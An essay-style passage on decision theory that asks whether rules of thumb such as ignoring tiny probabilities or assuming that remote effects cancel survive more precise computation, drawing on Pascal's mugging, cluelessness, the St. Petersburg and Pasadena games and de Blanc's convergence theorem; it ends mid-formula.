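# Do heuristic decision rules survive more precise computation by stronger agents?

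## The rules of thumb and what it means for them to survive

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard advice is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total. People seldom do this with very remote possibilities. They ignore them, round them off, or assume that the good and bad ones cancel out. These habits save effort and keep people from being swayed by a story with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. It is less clear what would happen to these habits in a stronger agent, one that computes more precisely than people do and has less need to save effort.

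Yudkowsky's (2007) blog post *Pascal's Mugging* gave the difficulty its best-known form. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world (in this story, a computer simulation) to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, one arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3 to the 27th power, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow step, so 3^^^3 is an exponential tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. The fourth arrow in the stranger's number repeats the three-arrow step.

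Under Solomonoff induction, an influential way of assigning probabilities, the threat is not improbable enough to offset the number of victims. This formal version of Occam's razor gives each hypothesis a prior probability of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, regardless of how much time or memory the program uses. Magic powers from outside the simulation take many bits to describe, because the program has to specify an outside world and an operator who is in touch with this one. But the program only has to specify these once, and adding another arrow to the number of victims then takes few extra bits. If an arrow takes ten bits, the probability falls by a factor of about a thousand while the number of victims goes from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky gives the example of a probability written as a decimal point followed by as many zeros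 as the Bible is long, and then a 1. Multiplying that fraction by 3^^^^3 still gives, near enough, 3^^^^3.

Yudkowsky wrote that a person would probably laugh and plan for the most likely explanation, that the mugger is "just a philosopher out for a fast buck". The post contrasts this person with a hypothetical AI that runs some bounded version of Solomonoff induction and calculates every probability. If the chances for and against the threat did not exactly cancel, the tiny difference would determine the AI's choice and outweigh even the fate of the Earth. Yudkowsky argued that the AI would not notice that anything had gone wrong, because an AI "is its code" and a chip does not check its code for reasonableness.

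The name comes from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies belief in God. Yudkowsky thought the wager easy to answer. There are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists, and infinities have so few distinguishing features that one can say they cancel. It is harder to say this of finite numbers.

Yudkowsky did not claim to know why the laugh is right. One repair would lower the probability of any hypothesis that needs an enormous computation, but his post calls this a hack, because by the same reasoning astronomers should suspect that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, which would take far less computation. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, recast the case as a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life for a wallet worth one happy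 day. Pascal puts the chance of delivery at one in 10 quadrillion, calculates an expected surplus of nearly 100 days, and hands over the wallet, even though the offer involves no infinite quantities.

Some philosophers reply that Pascal has the probability wrong. Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), describes two such replies. Peter Baumann argued that belief in the mugger's promise should fall faster than the promise grows. Robin Hanson suggested a similar penalty, on the grounds that in a world of very many people, they cannot all have total control over one another's existence, so the chance of being the one who does should shrink in proportion to their number. With Hanson's penalty, the expected harm from Yudkowsky's threat would no longer grow with the number of people threatened. Kosonen points out that the penalty applies less strongly when the prize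 is a longer life for the person choosing, because it is not so surprising to be in a special position to affect one's own future.

### Expected utility and fanaticism

The calculation that leads Pascal to give up the wallet is the orthodox one. Call an option, described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, a prospect. The expected utility of a prospect $X$ is

$$EU(X)=\sum_{o} p_X(o)\,u(o),$$

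where $p_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ under $X$ and $u(o)$ is its utility, a number for how good the outcome is compared with the alternatives. An online essay, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, has a small example. Charity A saves one person for certain, and Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. If utility is simply the number of lives saved, A scores 1 and B scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. So does a charity with a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000, and so does one with a $10^{-26}$ chance of saving $10^{27}$. Most people will follow the argument to B. Many find it hard to let someone die for the last of these.

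The example depends on that "if", because the formula doesn't require a thousand lives to count a thousand times as much as one. If utility is the square root of lives saved, B scores about 0.32 and A scores higher.

Why maximise this sum at all? The usual defence starts from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in 1944. In words:

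- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then mixing each with the same third prospect in the same proportion keeps X better.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

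Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be seen as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The agent's choices only have to fit this pattern, with no calculation required, so an agent that follows rules of thumb could in principle qualify. People also defend the axioms with money pumps, which are series of trades that leave anyone who breaks an axiom worse off with nothing in return.

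Continuity is the axiom that deals most directly with remote possibilities. Many people say that no chance of gaining $10 could justify even the smallest risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. When they do, they accept a small risk of death for $10, very likely without noticing.

Independence has a more famous difficulty, which Maurice Allais described in 1953. In one version, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the sure $2,400. Then they choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many take the chance of $2,500. The two choices differ only in a 66% chance of $2,400, which both options include in the first choice and neither includes in the second. Independence therefore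 requires anyone who prefers the sure $2,400 to prefer the 34% chance of $2,400 as well. A one-point difference in probability seems much larger to people when it separates 99% from certainty than when it separates 33% from 34%.

Fanaticism is the view that Pascal's reasoning generalises. In Kosonen's formulation, for any probability $p > 0$ and any finite utility $u$, there is some utility $U$ large enough that a chance $p$ of $U$, with things otherwise staying as they are, is better than $u$ for certain. A negative half mirrors this: for any certain loss, some possible loss is terrible enough that a chance $p$ of it is worse. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) frames the issue as whether one should make any finite sacrifice for a tiny probability of a gain if the gain is large enough.

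Expected utility implies the positive half if the utility function has no ceiling. The gamble is worth $pU$, which exceeds $u$ whenever $U$ exceeds $u/p$, and without a ceiling there is always such a $U$. The lack of a ceiling is an extra assumption, and Kosonen argues that the standard axioms rule it out. In practice, a high ceiling does nearly as much harm as none. Bostrom's mugger can exploit anyone whose utility rises in proportion to the number of happy days until somewhat past 10 quadrillion.

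### Three rules that keep the wallet shut

Someone who sends the mugger away could be relying on any of three rules.

The simplest rule is to ignore tiny probabilities. The agent treats any outcome less likely than a chosen threshold as having probability zero, and calculates as usual with the rest. Philosophers call this small-probability discounting, and it has a long history and several versions. If the threshold is one in a million, the mugger's one-in-10-quadrillion chance counts as zero, so handing over the wallet is a pure loss.

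Another rule is to round off small differences, treating two probabilities or two values as equal when they are close. This rule can apply where the first does not. One vote in a national election barely changes either candidate's chance of winning, so a voter who rounds off small differences will conclude that the vote changes nothing. A voter who ignores only tiny probabilities will still consider both results, because neither candidate's victory is improbable.

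The last rule is to assume cancellation, which means treating an act's remote good and bad effects as equally likely and so leaving them out. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of typing QWERTYUIOP. For all anyone knows, this might cause vast suffering through some quirk of whoever runs the simulation, but it might just as easily prevent it, so the possibility is no reason to stop typing.

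All three rules lead to the same response to the mugger, and in ordinary life they agree so often that people have little reason to ask which one they are using. A stronger agent can tell them apart because each depends on a different kind of imprecision: the first on a cut-off, the second on a margin of error, and the third on having no evidence about which way a remote effect would go.

### What more precise computation could mean

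An agent can be more precise in its probabilities. Suppose Pascal puts the chance of the 1,000 quadrillion happy days at three in 10 quadrillion if he pays and two in 10 quadrillion if he does not. Most people would call both figures practically nil, but the difference between them is worth 100 happy days in expectation. Yudkowsky had this sort of precision in mind when he described an AI that will not dismiss probabilities as "large" or "small". It most threatens cancellation, which requires the two sides to be equal and not just similar.

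An agent can also be more precise about the partition, which is how it divides up the possibilities. Leonard Savage's 1954 version of decision theory starts from a list of states of the world and the outcome each act would have in each state. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, the states might be "rain" and "no rain", and a more precise list would split rain into drizzle and downpour. If the split makes no difference to how good the outcomes are, expected utility stays the same, because the probabilities of drizzle and downpour add up to the probability of rain. But a rule applied to each piece separately can give a different answer after the split. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a later post, Yudkowsky observes that anyone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the exact sequence has seen an event with odds of about a million to one against it. Every sequence is that improbable,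 and one of them had to come up. An agent that described the flips this finely and ignored anything below one in a million would ignore every possible outcome.

Considering more hypotheses is different from doing more precise arithmetic, and if either kind of precision causes the mugging, it is the first. An agent that has only considered that the mugger might be joking or swindling can calculate to a hundred decimal places without 3^^^^3 lives ever entering the sum. They enter when the agent considers that the mugger might be an operator outside the simulation. There are endless other hypotheses like this because, as *Pascal's Muggle* notes, it is easy to construct scenarios that grow in size vastly faster than in complexity.

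The number of choices an agent considers together also matters. The textbook argument for expected utility is that over many independent gambles, the average result very probably comes close to the expected one, so a gamble that looks foolish on its own may belong to a sensible policy. But however long the run, the average need not come close to the expected result. Kosonen imagines Satan offering humanity a flip of a heavily biased coin every fifty years, with tails bringing fifty years of agony for everyone and heads an immense number of happy planets. Over 20 million flips, the chance of even one heads is less than one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros, where a googol is $10^{100}$). If the prize is big enough, expected utility favours accepting every time, even though the almost certain result is a billion years of torture.

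A rule that seems harmless in each choice alone can also turn out to be harmful when the choices are considered together. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a case in which a devil visits someone with a year left to live and offers ten happy years instead, with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. The next offer is a hundred years at $0.999^2$, then a thousand at $0.999^3$, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the remaining chance by 0.1%, a difference people tend to round off. Ten trades give ten billion years with a probability of 0.99, which is a very good bargain, but after 50,000 trades the chance of surviving is below one in $10^{21}$.

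### Three senses of "survive"

Suppose an agent becomes more precise in one of these ways. Whether a rule survives the change depends on what one wanted from it.

If a rule is meant as an approximation, it survives if its answers stay close to those of the exact calculation. This is easy to check for small stakes. Ignoring a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 costs a thousandth of a cent on average. If an agent ignores a single possibility less likely than a threshold $t$, and the choice can make a difference of at most $M$ units of utility there, the mistake is smaller than $t \times M$. If the agent ignores $n$ such possibilities, the bound is $n \times t \times M$. So the rule is safe while $M$ and $n$ stay modest, but in the mugging $M$ is very large. This test doesn't suit someone who thinks Pascal should have kept the wallet even though the exact calculation favors handing it over.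 That person wants the rule to correct the calculation, and uses it because its answer is different.

A rule survives in a second sense if its user would still endorse its verdict after learning more. *Tiny probabilities of great value* calls the matching requirement Negative Reflection: if A is not better than B whatever the answer to some question, then A is not better than B before the answer is known. The essay's example is a traveller in the tropics who expects either heavy rain or burning sun. The traveller would rather have an umbrella in the rain and does not mind either way in the sun, so it would be odd to prefer leaving it behind while still unsure of the weather. People can apply this test without agreeing that expected utility is right, because it compares a rule's own verdicts before and after the news. Wilkinson uses it in *In defence of fanaticism* to argue that opponents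 of fanaticism may have to accept judgements they know they would reject if they learned more.

The third sense is about agents that can change how they choose. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, calls an agent *reflectively stable* in some regard if, when free to build a successor or modify its own code, it will only build one that thinks similarly in that regard. An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in that goal, because it will build only other agents that care about paperclips. An agent content with any plan above a certain expected utility is not stable in how it chooses. It would approve a successor like itself, but it might equally approve one that maximises, since that would be good enough too. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski treats reflective stability as a test of rationality in general, and calls a decision theory that recommends switching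 to a different one "in some sense inconsistent".

A rule can survive in one of these senses and fail in another. A stronger agent may drop a good approximation once it can do the exact calculation with almost no effort. An agent that ignores tiny probabilities may well keep that rule when free to rewrite itself, however far the rule strays from expected utility, because it ignores the possibilities that count against the rule when deciding whether to change it. The following sections test the rules in these three senses, starting with cancellation, the assumption whose failure lets a man who wants five dollars exploit Yudkowsky's AI.

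## Assuming that remote possibilities cancel

Of the three rules, cancellation is the one people most easily mistake for a calculation. It supposes that for every remote good an act might bring, an equally large and equally likely remote harm offsets it. Helping a stranger might lead, through a long chain of accidents, to a cure for cancer, but another chain might lead to a war. Since a choice turns on how two acts compare, one can also put the rule this way: a remote outcome is as likely to follow from one act as from the other. If the outcome has value $V$, and acts $A$ and $B$ would lead to it with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, then it adds

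$$(p_A-p_B)\,V$$

to the difference between their expected utilities. The rule sets this term to zero and leaves the choice to the effects the agent can foresee.

The many-gods reply to Pascal's wager assumes that remote possibilities cancel. Denis Diderot gave an early version in the eighteenth century when he remarked that an imam could argue just as Pascal did. Anyone can add further gods until belief no longer has an obvious advantage. If the rewards are infinite, the rival gods need not be equally likely for the reply to work. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an infinite reward and a one-in-a-trillion chance of it both have infinite expected utility, so preferring the better chance requires a further rule. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Pascal's Mugging* that when the reward is finite, any difference between the chances stays in the sum, multiplied by the size of the reward.

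Suppose a disaster would destroy $10^{30}$ units of utility, and its probability is $1.0001 \times 10^{-20}$ if the agent refuses a demand and $1.0000 \times 10^{-20}$ if the agent pays. The difference of $10^{-24}$ is worth a million units in favour of paying, but it disappears when both probabilities are rounded to two significant figures. The rounded figures don't justify treating the difference as zero, because each probability could be anywhere from 0.995 to 1.05 times $10^{-20}$, and the difference could therefore be worth up to about 550 million units in either direction. If paying loses the agent five units, it can safely ignore the disaster only if the two probabilities agree to about one part in two billion.

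Nobody can measure such small probabilities precisely enough to show that they are equal. Any good reason to treat them as equal would therefore have to be an argument that they must be equal whatever their size.

### Effects that do not cancel and expectations that do

Most of the philosophical debate is about everyday acts, such as helping an old lady across the road. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the remote effects of such an act do not die away like the furthest ripples on a pond, which is how J. J. C. Smart described them in 1973. Stopping to help changes by a few seconds when the helper, the old lady and the people they meet arrive anywhere that day. Some of the people affected will conceive a child, and a delay of seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child then grows up, does different things and has different descendants.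 Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, gives a deliberately exaggerated example in which entering a pub one millisecond later produces a line of moral monsters instead of a line of saints.

The effects do not even out, either. If each one is equally likely to be good or bad, and all are independent and the same size, their running total is a random walk. Its average position stays at zero, but its average distance from zero grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. After a million effects, the total is on average about 800 times the size of a single effect away from zero. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident about which of two acts will turn out better.

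An agent that maximises expected utility does not need to know that. It only needs the probabilities to match, and Greaves argues that they do in cases like this one. For each of the countless stories in which helping the old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which *not* helping her does. If the agent gives each story and its counterpart the same probability, then $p_A - p_B$ is exactly zero, so the size of $V$ does not matter.

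In 2000, James Lenman denied that anyone is entitled to assume that remote possibilities cancel. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarizes his argument. Many acts affect who will exist, so their foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of their total consequences. If only consequences matter, it is nearly impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But this is easy to tell, so consequentialism is false.

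A consequentialist who replies that the unforeseen effects cancel in expectation needs something like the Principle of Indifference, which says that possibilities should get equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, as do many philosophers of probability, because its answers depend on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but $1/n$ if they are the $n$ possible colours.

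Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted form of the principle. Medical researchers who start from a "flat" prior, which favours no hypothesis in advance, are using a version of it, and a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing a test result. Nobody has yet stated the right restriction. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, Mason (2004) is less hopeful about the foundations but reaches a similar practical conclusion. Mason argues that we cannot defend the principle independently, but that practical rationality as a whole would collapse without it. Greaves's answer is convincing at least for the old lady, because the story and its counterpart differ only in which act comes first. Any way of dividing up one set of stories divides the other in the same way, so the choice of partition does not affect this symmetry.

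### What finer calculation does to a symmetry

If an agent has an argument of this kind, more precise calculation will not change the result. The chance of the dictator is the same on both sides, so it cancels whatever its value. The agent facing the $10^{30}$-unit disaster had no such argument. It treated the two chances as equal because it had calculated them to only two significant figures, and three more figures were enough to show that they differ.

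Calculation can also break a real symmetry by settling a question the weaker agent couldn't, rather than by making an estimate more precise. Someone without a computer has no reason to think the trillionth digit of pi is odd rather than even, and should bet on either at equal odds. An agent that computes the digit knows which it is, although it has made no new observation. Similarly, an agent with enough data about the atmosphere and enough computing power might work out which movement of a hand leads to a hurricane. The hurricane would then be a foreseeable effect of that movement and would count like any other. The weaker agent was still right to expect a net effect of zero, given what it could work out.

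Other cases lack this symmetry from the start. Greaves calls the old lady's case *simple* cluelessness and contrasts it with *complex* cluelessness. In a complex case, we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be substantially better, different reasons to think that the other act's would be, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves gives the example of a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it prevents deaths among children under five. But saving a child also changes the size of the population. It adds one person for perhaps sixty years, then that person's children, and lower child mortality affects how many children other families have. Some people think the world has too many people and others think it has too few, and the two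 views rest on different evidence. The appearance of symmetry, Greaves writes, "disappears as soon as we probe to a deeper level". No plausible principle makes two conclusions equally likely whenever the arguments between them are inconclusive. Anyone who assumes that these effects cancel is guessing, and an agent that considers more hypotheses will find more reasons on each side without finding that they balance.

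Greaves's distinction may not hold up under very fine calculation. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that it fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves allows. Choosing between two chairs looks like a simple case. One chair is nearer, so it takes less time to reach, and the other is older and slightly more likely to have splinters. Nobody has reason to agonise over this. But each difference affects what happens afterwards, and an agent that needs two chances to agree to one part in two billion cannot assume that a splinter leaves them equal. The old lady's case has asymmetries too, since helping her takes time and makes her happier. Greaves can count any known tendency of this sort as a foreseeable effect and keep the symmetry for the rest, but a very precise agent foresees more effects, so fewer are left to cancel.

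### When more computation yields no single number

So far the agent has had an exact probability for everything, even if it had to work to find it. Greaves considers the possibility that in complex cases it should not have one. The evidence might support many probability functions without favouring any of them, and a rational agent might then keep the whole set, which philosophers call its *representor*.

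Suppose some functions in the set give the disaster a probability $10^{-24}$ higher if the agent refuses, and others give it a probability $10^{-24}$ higher if the agent pays. The expected benefit of paying then ranges from minus a million units to plus a million. A faster computer can calculate the ends of this range to a thousand decimal places, but it cannot narrow the range to a single value, because the range comes from the evidence, not from rounding.

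Including the price shows how this differs from cancellation. If the remote effects cancelled, the agent should refuse, because paying would lose five units. With imprecise probabilities, the value of paying ranges from −1,000,005 to +999,995, so the agent still can't tell whether to pay. Greaves discusses three rules for such cases, none of which requires the agent to keep its money. A liberal rule permits any act unless some alternative does better on every probability function in the set, so it permits both refusing and paying. A restrictive rule forbids an act if some alternative does better on even one function, so it forbids both. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate which acts are permissible, and Greaves thinks this best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

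An orthodox Bayesian would answer that a rational agent settles on one probability function, by whatever means, and follows it. Greaves allows that this may be correct. Following one function restores a single expected value, but two agents with the same evidence could settle on different functions and reach opposite conclusions about whether to pay, each by a margin of a million units.

### The many-muggers reply

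Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, try to bring the many-gods reply back for finite stakes. They continue Bostrom's dialogue until a Stranger steps out of the shadows and explains why Pascal can keep his wallet. The argument has four steps:

1. To compare expected utilities, Pascal has to consider what might happen if he refuses as well as what might happen if he pays.
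2. Pascal gives the mugger's story some probability because he will not give zero to anything possible. So he must also give some probability to other strange events, such as a companion of the mugger handing him the same 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss *because* he refused.
3. For every unlikely outcome of paying there is, as far as Pascal can tell, an unlikely outcome of refusing with the same probability and the same value.
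4. The two sets therefore have equal expected utility, and Pascal can leave both out. All that remains is the loss of the wallet.

On this account, the mugger's trick is to draw attention to the remote possibilities on only one side. Hiller and Hasan stress that they are not ignoring possibilities for being improbable. Pascal should worry that the mugger will knock him out, even though the chance of this in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute, because stepping back lowers each of those chances. Similarly, a frivolous drive is somewhat more likely to worsen the climate than to improve it. These risks stay in the calculation because no equally likely possibility on the other side cancels them.

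The argument depends on the third step. The Stranger concedes that some of the possibilities may be likelier than others "in some objective sense", and says only that Pascal has no reason to assign more expected value to one set than to the other. If the two sets were symmetrical, like the stories about the old lady, a restricted Principle of Indifference would let Pascal infer from this that their expected values are exactly equal. But they aren't symmetrical, because a man in the alley has promised to reward Pascal for paying, and nobody has promised to reward him for refusing.

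As the mugger offers more, refusing also requires a closer match between Pascal's chances of the reward with and without paying. In Bostrom's version, the offer is worth 100 days in expectation and the wallet is worth one, so Pascal should refuse only if his chance of the same bliss after refusing is more than 99% of his chance after paying. If the offer is a thousand times larger and his chance after paying stays the same, the two chances must agree to within one part in 100,000. A judgment that they are equal "as far as Pascal can tell" is much too imprecise to establish that.

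The mugger's promise might be some evidence that he will deliver. When a commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that the possibilities cancel, another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others objected that this is a poor guide to a being from outside the simulation, or to a man with an obvious motive to lie. Hiller and Hasan argue from Bayes' theorem that the request is evidence *against* the mugger's powers, because a being that could grant quadrillions of happy days would be unlikely to ask for a wallet, while ordinary swindlers often do.

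They are probably right about that, but Pascal needs to know whether, *if* the mugger has the powers, paying makes the reward more likely than refusing does. Suppose the request lowers the chance that he has them to one in $10^{20}$, and that if he has them, he would deliver the bliss 60% of the time if Pascal pays and 40% of the time if not. Paying then raises the chance of the reward by $2 \times 10^{-21}$. If the reward is 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss, that increase is worth about three minutes of bliss, and Pascal keeps the wallet. If the mugger offers a thousand times as many days without becoming less believable, paying is worth two days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

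Pascal also has reasons to refuse. The mugger may be testing whether he gives in to such offers, and may reward him for refusing. Pascal could also give the money to a malaria charity and save a child who grows up to do even more good than the mugger promises. That may be likelier than the mugger's story, and if so, an exact calculation would favour keeping the wallet. But these possibilities are not counterparts of the promise, and nothing guarantees that they offset it exactly. Pascal's position looks much more like complex cluelessness than like the case of the old lady crossing the road. And if there are infinitely many possibilities on each side, pairing them off may not settle the totals, because the value of some infinite sums depends on the order of the terms.

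The many-muggers argument therefore gives Pascal good reason to say he does not know which choice has the higher expected utility, but it does not show that the remote possibilities contribute nothing. This gap matters for Hiller and Hasan because they want to keep classical decision theory intact, which leaves them no other reason to refuse the mugger. Just after telling the mugger that the two totals are equal, the Stranger admits that if they are not, "then maybe he should take your offer".

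## When exact calculation has no answer

In Hiller and Hasan's paper, the Stranger and the mugger argue about whether paying and refusing have the same expected utility. Both assume that each choice has one. If utility has no upper bound, a choice may not have an expected utility, and then a rule of thumb has no exact value to approximate.

### A sum that keeps growing

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who thought that people should neglect very small chances, posed the oldest example in 1713. In the modern version of the St. Petersburg game, a player keeps flipping a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes $n$ flips, the prize has a utility of $2^n$. The expected utility is

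$$\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac14\cdot 4+\tfrac18\cdot 8+\cdots = 1+1+1+\cdots$$

An agent that adds the first $N$ terms values the game at $N$, so a faster agent with time for a million terms will pay up to a million, while one with time for only a thousand will pay up to 1,000. The larger estimate is no closer to the truth, because the sum has no finite value. A player who pays 1,000 profits only if the coin takes at least ten flips, which has a chance of 1 in 512. A player who pays a million needs at least twenty flips, which has a chance of 1 in 524,288.

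Ignoring small probabilities gives a finite answer, but that answer depends on the threshold and doesn't approximate any exact value. An agent that ignores outcomes less likely than one in a million values the game at 19, while an agent with a threshold of one in a billion values it at 29.

The original prizes were sums of money, and in 1728 Gabriel Cramér answered that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. If utility is the square root of the prize, the game Cramér considered is worth only about 2.9 units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that larger prizes bring the problem back, which is why the modern version states the prizes in utility. Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is lying, since no bank could cover every prize. If it is certain that the bank can pay at most $2^{40}$ dollars, about a trillion,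 the game's expected payout is just $41. But Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that any chance of a genuine offer is enough, because a positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity. If crossing the road has a one-in-a-googol chance of leading to the game, crossing the road has infinite expected utility, and so does staying put if it has any such chance.

When expected utilities are infinite, they cannot rank even easy cases. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game however the coin lands, yet both have infinite expected utility. Colyvan proposed subtracting one option's payoff from the other's in each state, then adding up the differences weighted by their probabilities. This makes Petrograd better by exactly one unit. The method works when the weighted differences have a sum.

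### A sum that depends on its order

In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Hájek described in 2004, the player can also lose. The player again flips until the coin lands heads. If this takes an odd number of flips, the player wins $2^n/n$ units, and if it takes an even number, the player pays $2^n/n$. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

$$1-\tfrac12+\tfrac13-\tfrac14+\tfrac15-\cdots=\ln 2\approx 0.69.$$

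Now take the same terms in a different order, with four negative terms after each positive one:

$$\left(1-\tfrac12-\tfrac14-\tfrac16-\tfrac18\right)+\left(\tfrac13-\tfrac1{10}-\tfrac1{12}-\tfrac1{14}-\tfrac1{16}\right)+\cdots=0.$$

Every term still appears exactly once. The running total is about −0.04 after the first group and −0.03 after the second, and approaches zero. If the game costs half a unit to play, an agent that adds the terms in the first order will play and one that adds them in the second order will refuse.

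The order of the payoffs should not matter, because it belongs to the list and not to the game. Nover and Hájek imagine writing the payoffs on cards, dropping them and picking them up in a new order. Nobody would think the game had changed. With a finite number of cards, the total would not change either. Here, though, the order can change the total, because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity. Someone who wants a total of 100 can add positive terms until the total passes 100, then negative terms until it falls below 100, and keep alternating. Since the terms shrink towards zero, the total approaches 100. Bernhard Riemann proved that the same method works for any number.

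Kenny Easwaran has defended the figure of 0.69, or $\ln 2$. If a player commits in advance to enough plays, the average result will almost certainly be close to it. That is a good reason to use the figure for a long series of Pasadena games, but a weaker one for a single play. It does not help with hypotheses about muggers and simulations, which have no natural order and which nobody tests in long series.

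### Solomonoff induction and de Blanc's theorem

These games are more than philosophical curiosities, because an agent that uses Solomonoff induction, the method behind Yudkowsky's mugging, faces a similar problem in every choice.

Suppose an agent sees a string of 0s and 1s and wants to predict the next digit. It considers every computer program whose output starts with that string. A program of $K$ bits again gets a weight of $2^{-K}$, the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The agent then predicts the next digit from the programs' weighted predictions. After 01010101, the short program "repeat 01 forever" gets more weight than the longer "print 01 a million times, then print only 1s". No real computer can carry this out in full, because some programs run forever without printing another digit and no general test can identify them all.

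Solomonoff induction predicts well. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* shows that if a computable process produces the data, the total expected squared error of the predictions is finite, so the errors approach zero. Long programs can't distort the predictions much, because the probability a hypothesis gives a digit must lie between 0 and 1. They can distort expected utility far more if utility is unbounded.

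The mathematician Peter de Blanc turned this contrast into a theorem in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). The environment is an unknown function that takes a number from the agent and returns another number. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives some positive probability to every computable function that fits its observations so far.
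- These probabilities have a computable floor. For each program in a numbered list, some formula gives a positive number that the probability of the matching hypothesis never falls below. Giving the $i$th program a weight of $2^{-i}$ would do.
- Utility depends on the number returned, and its size is always at least that of some computable function that grows without limit.

So the expected utility of any input the agent has not yet tried does not converge. For a computable utility function, expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

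The proof uses a function $B(n)$, the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs in the list outputs. No computable function $f$ can stay above $B$. If one did, someone could write a program that finds its own place in the list, $m$, then calculates $f(m)$ and outputs $f(m)+1$. $B(m)$ would then be at least $f(m)+1$, which contradicts the assumption that $f$ stays above $B$.

The probability of a hypothesis has a computable lower bound, so its reciprocal has a computable upper bound, and $B$ exceeds that upper bound infinitely often. Each time, we can use the program that holds the record to build a hypothesis in which the environment matches the agent's observations so far and then returns something with a utility at least as large as the record. The probability of this hypothesis multiplied by the size of its utility is at least 1. There are infinitely many such terms, so the sum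 does not converge. More observations do not help, because we can always build new hypotheses that fit them.

The sequel, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, and whose utility depends on everything it perceives. If a computable utility function has no upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it also has no lower bound, the expected utility is always undefined.

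If an agent works through the hypotheses one at a time, its choice depends on when it stops. After a million hypotheses, some act might lead by three units. Under the next hypothesis, which has a probability of $10^{-30}$, that act causes a loss of $10^{40}$, which lowers its estimate by ten billion units. Under a later one, with a probability of $10^{-60}$, the act brings a gain of $10^{80}$, which raises the estimate by far more. Colyvan's method of subtracting first does not help, because in some hypotheses the enormous outcome follows only one of the acts, so the running total of the differences does not settle either.

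De Blanc lists four possible responses: a bounded utility function (which may be the simplest), a smaller set of hypotheses, an uncomputable utility function, or a utility function that depends on something other than perceptions. The last is attractive because most people care about their families, not just their perceptions of them. But it only makes the proof inapplicable, and the sum may still diverge.

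Even if every policy has a finite value, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a utility function for which the agent should eventually take a certain action, but always does better by waiting one more step. For instance, acting at step $n$ might be worth $1-1/n$, and never acting might be worth 0. The paper therefore requires utility to be continuous, which means roughly that histories that share a long enough beginning must have nearly the same utility.

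### Changing the prior

Another way to make the sum converge is to give enormous stakes much lower probabilities, as Hanson's penalty does in proportion to the number of people affected. Yudkowsky took it up in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) under the name *leverage penalty*. On its own it is not enough. If each hypothesis has a probability of $1/N$ and promises to save $N$ lives, each contributes one life to the sum, and there are infinitely many of them. Yudkowsky therefore combined it with the penalty for complexity, so that a hypothesis contributes about

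$$2^{-K}\times\frac1N\times N=2^{-K},$$

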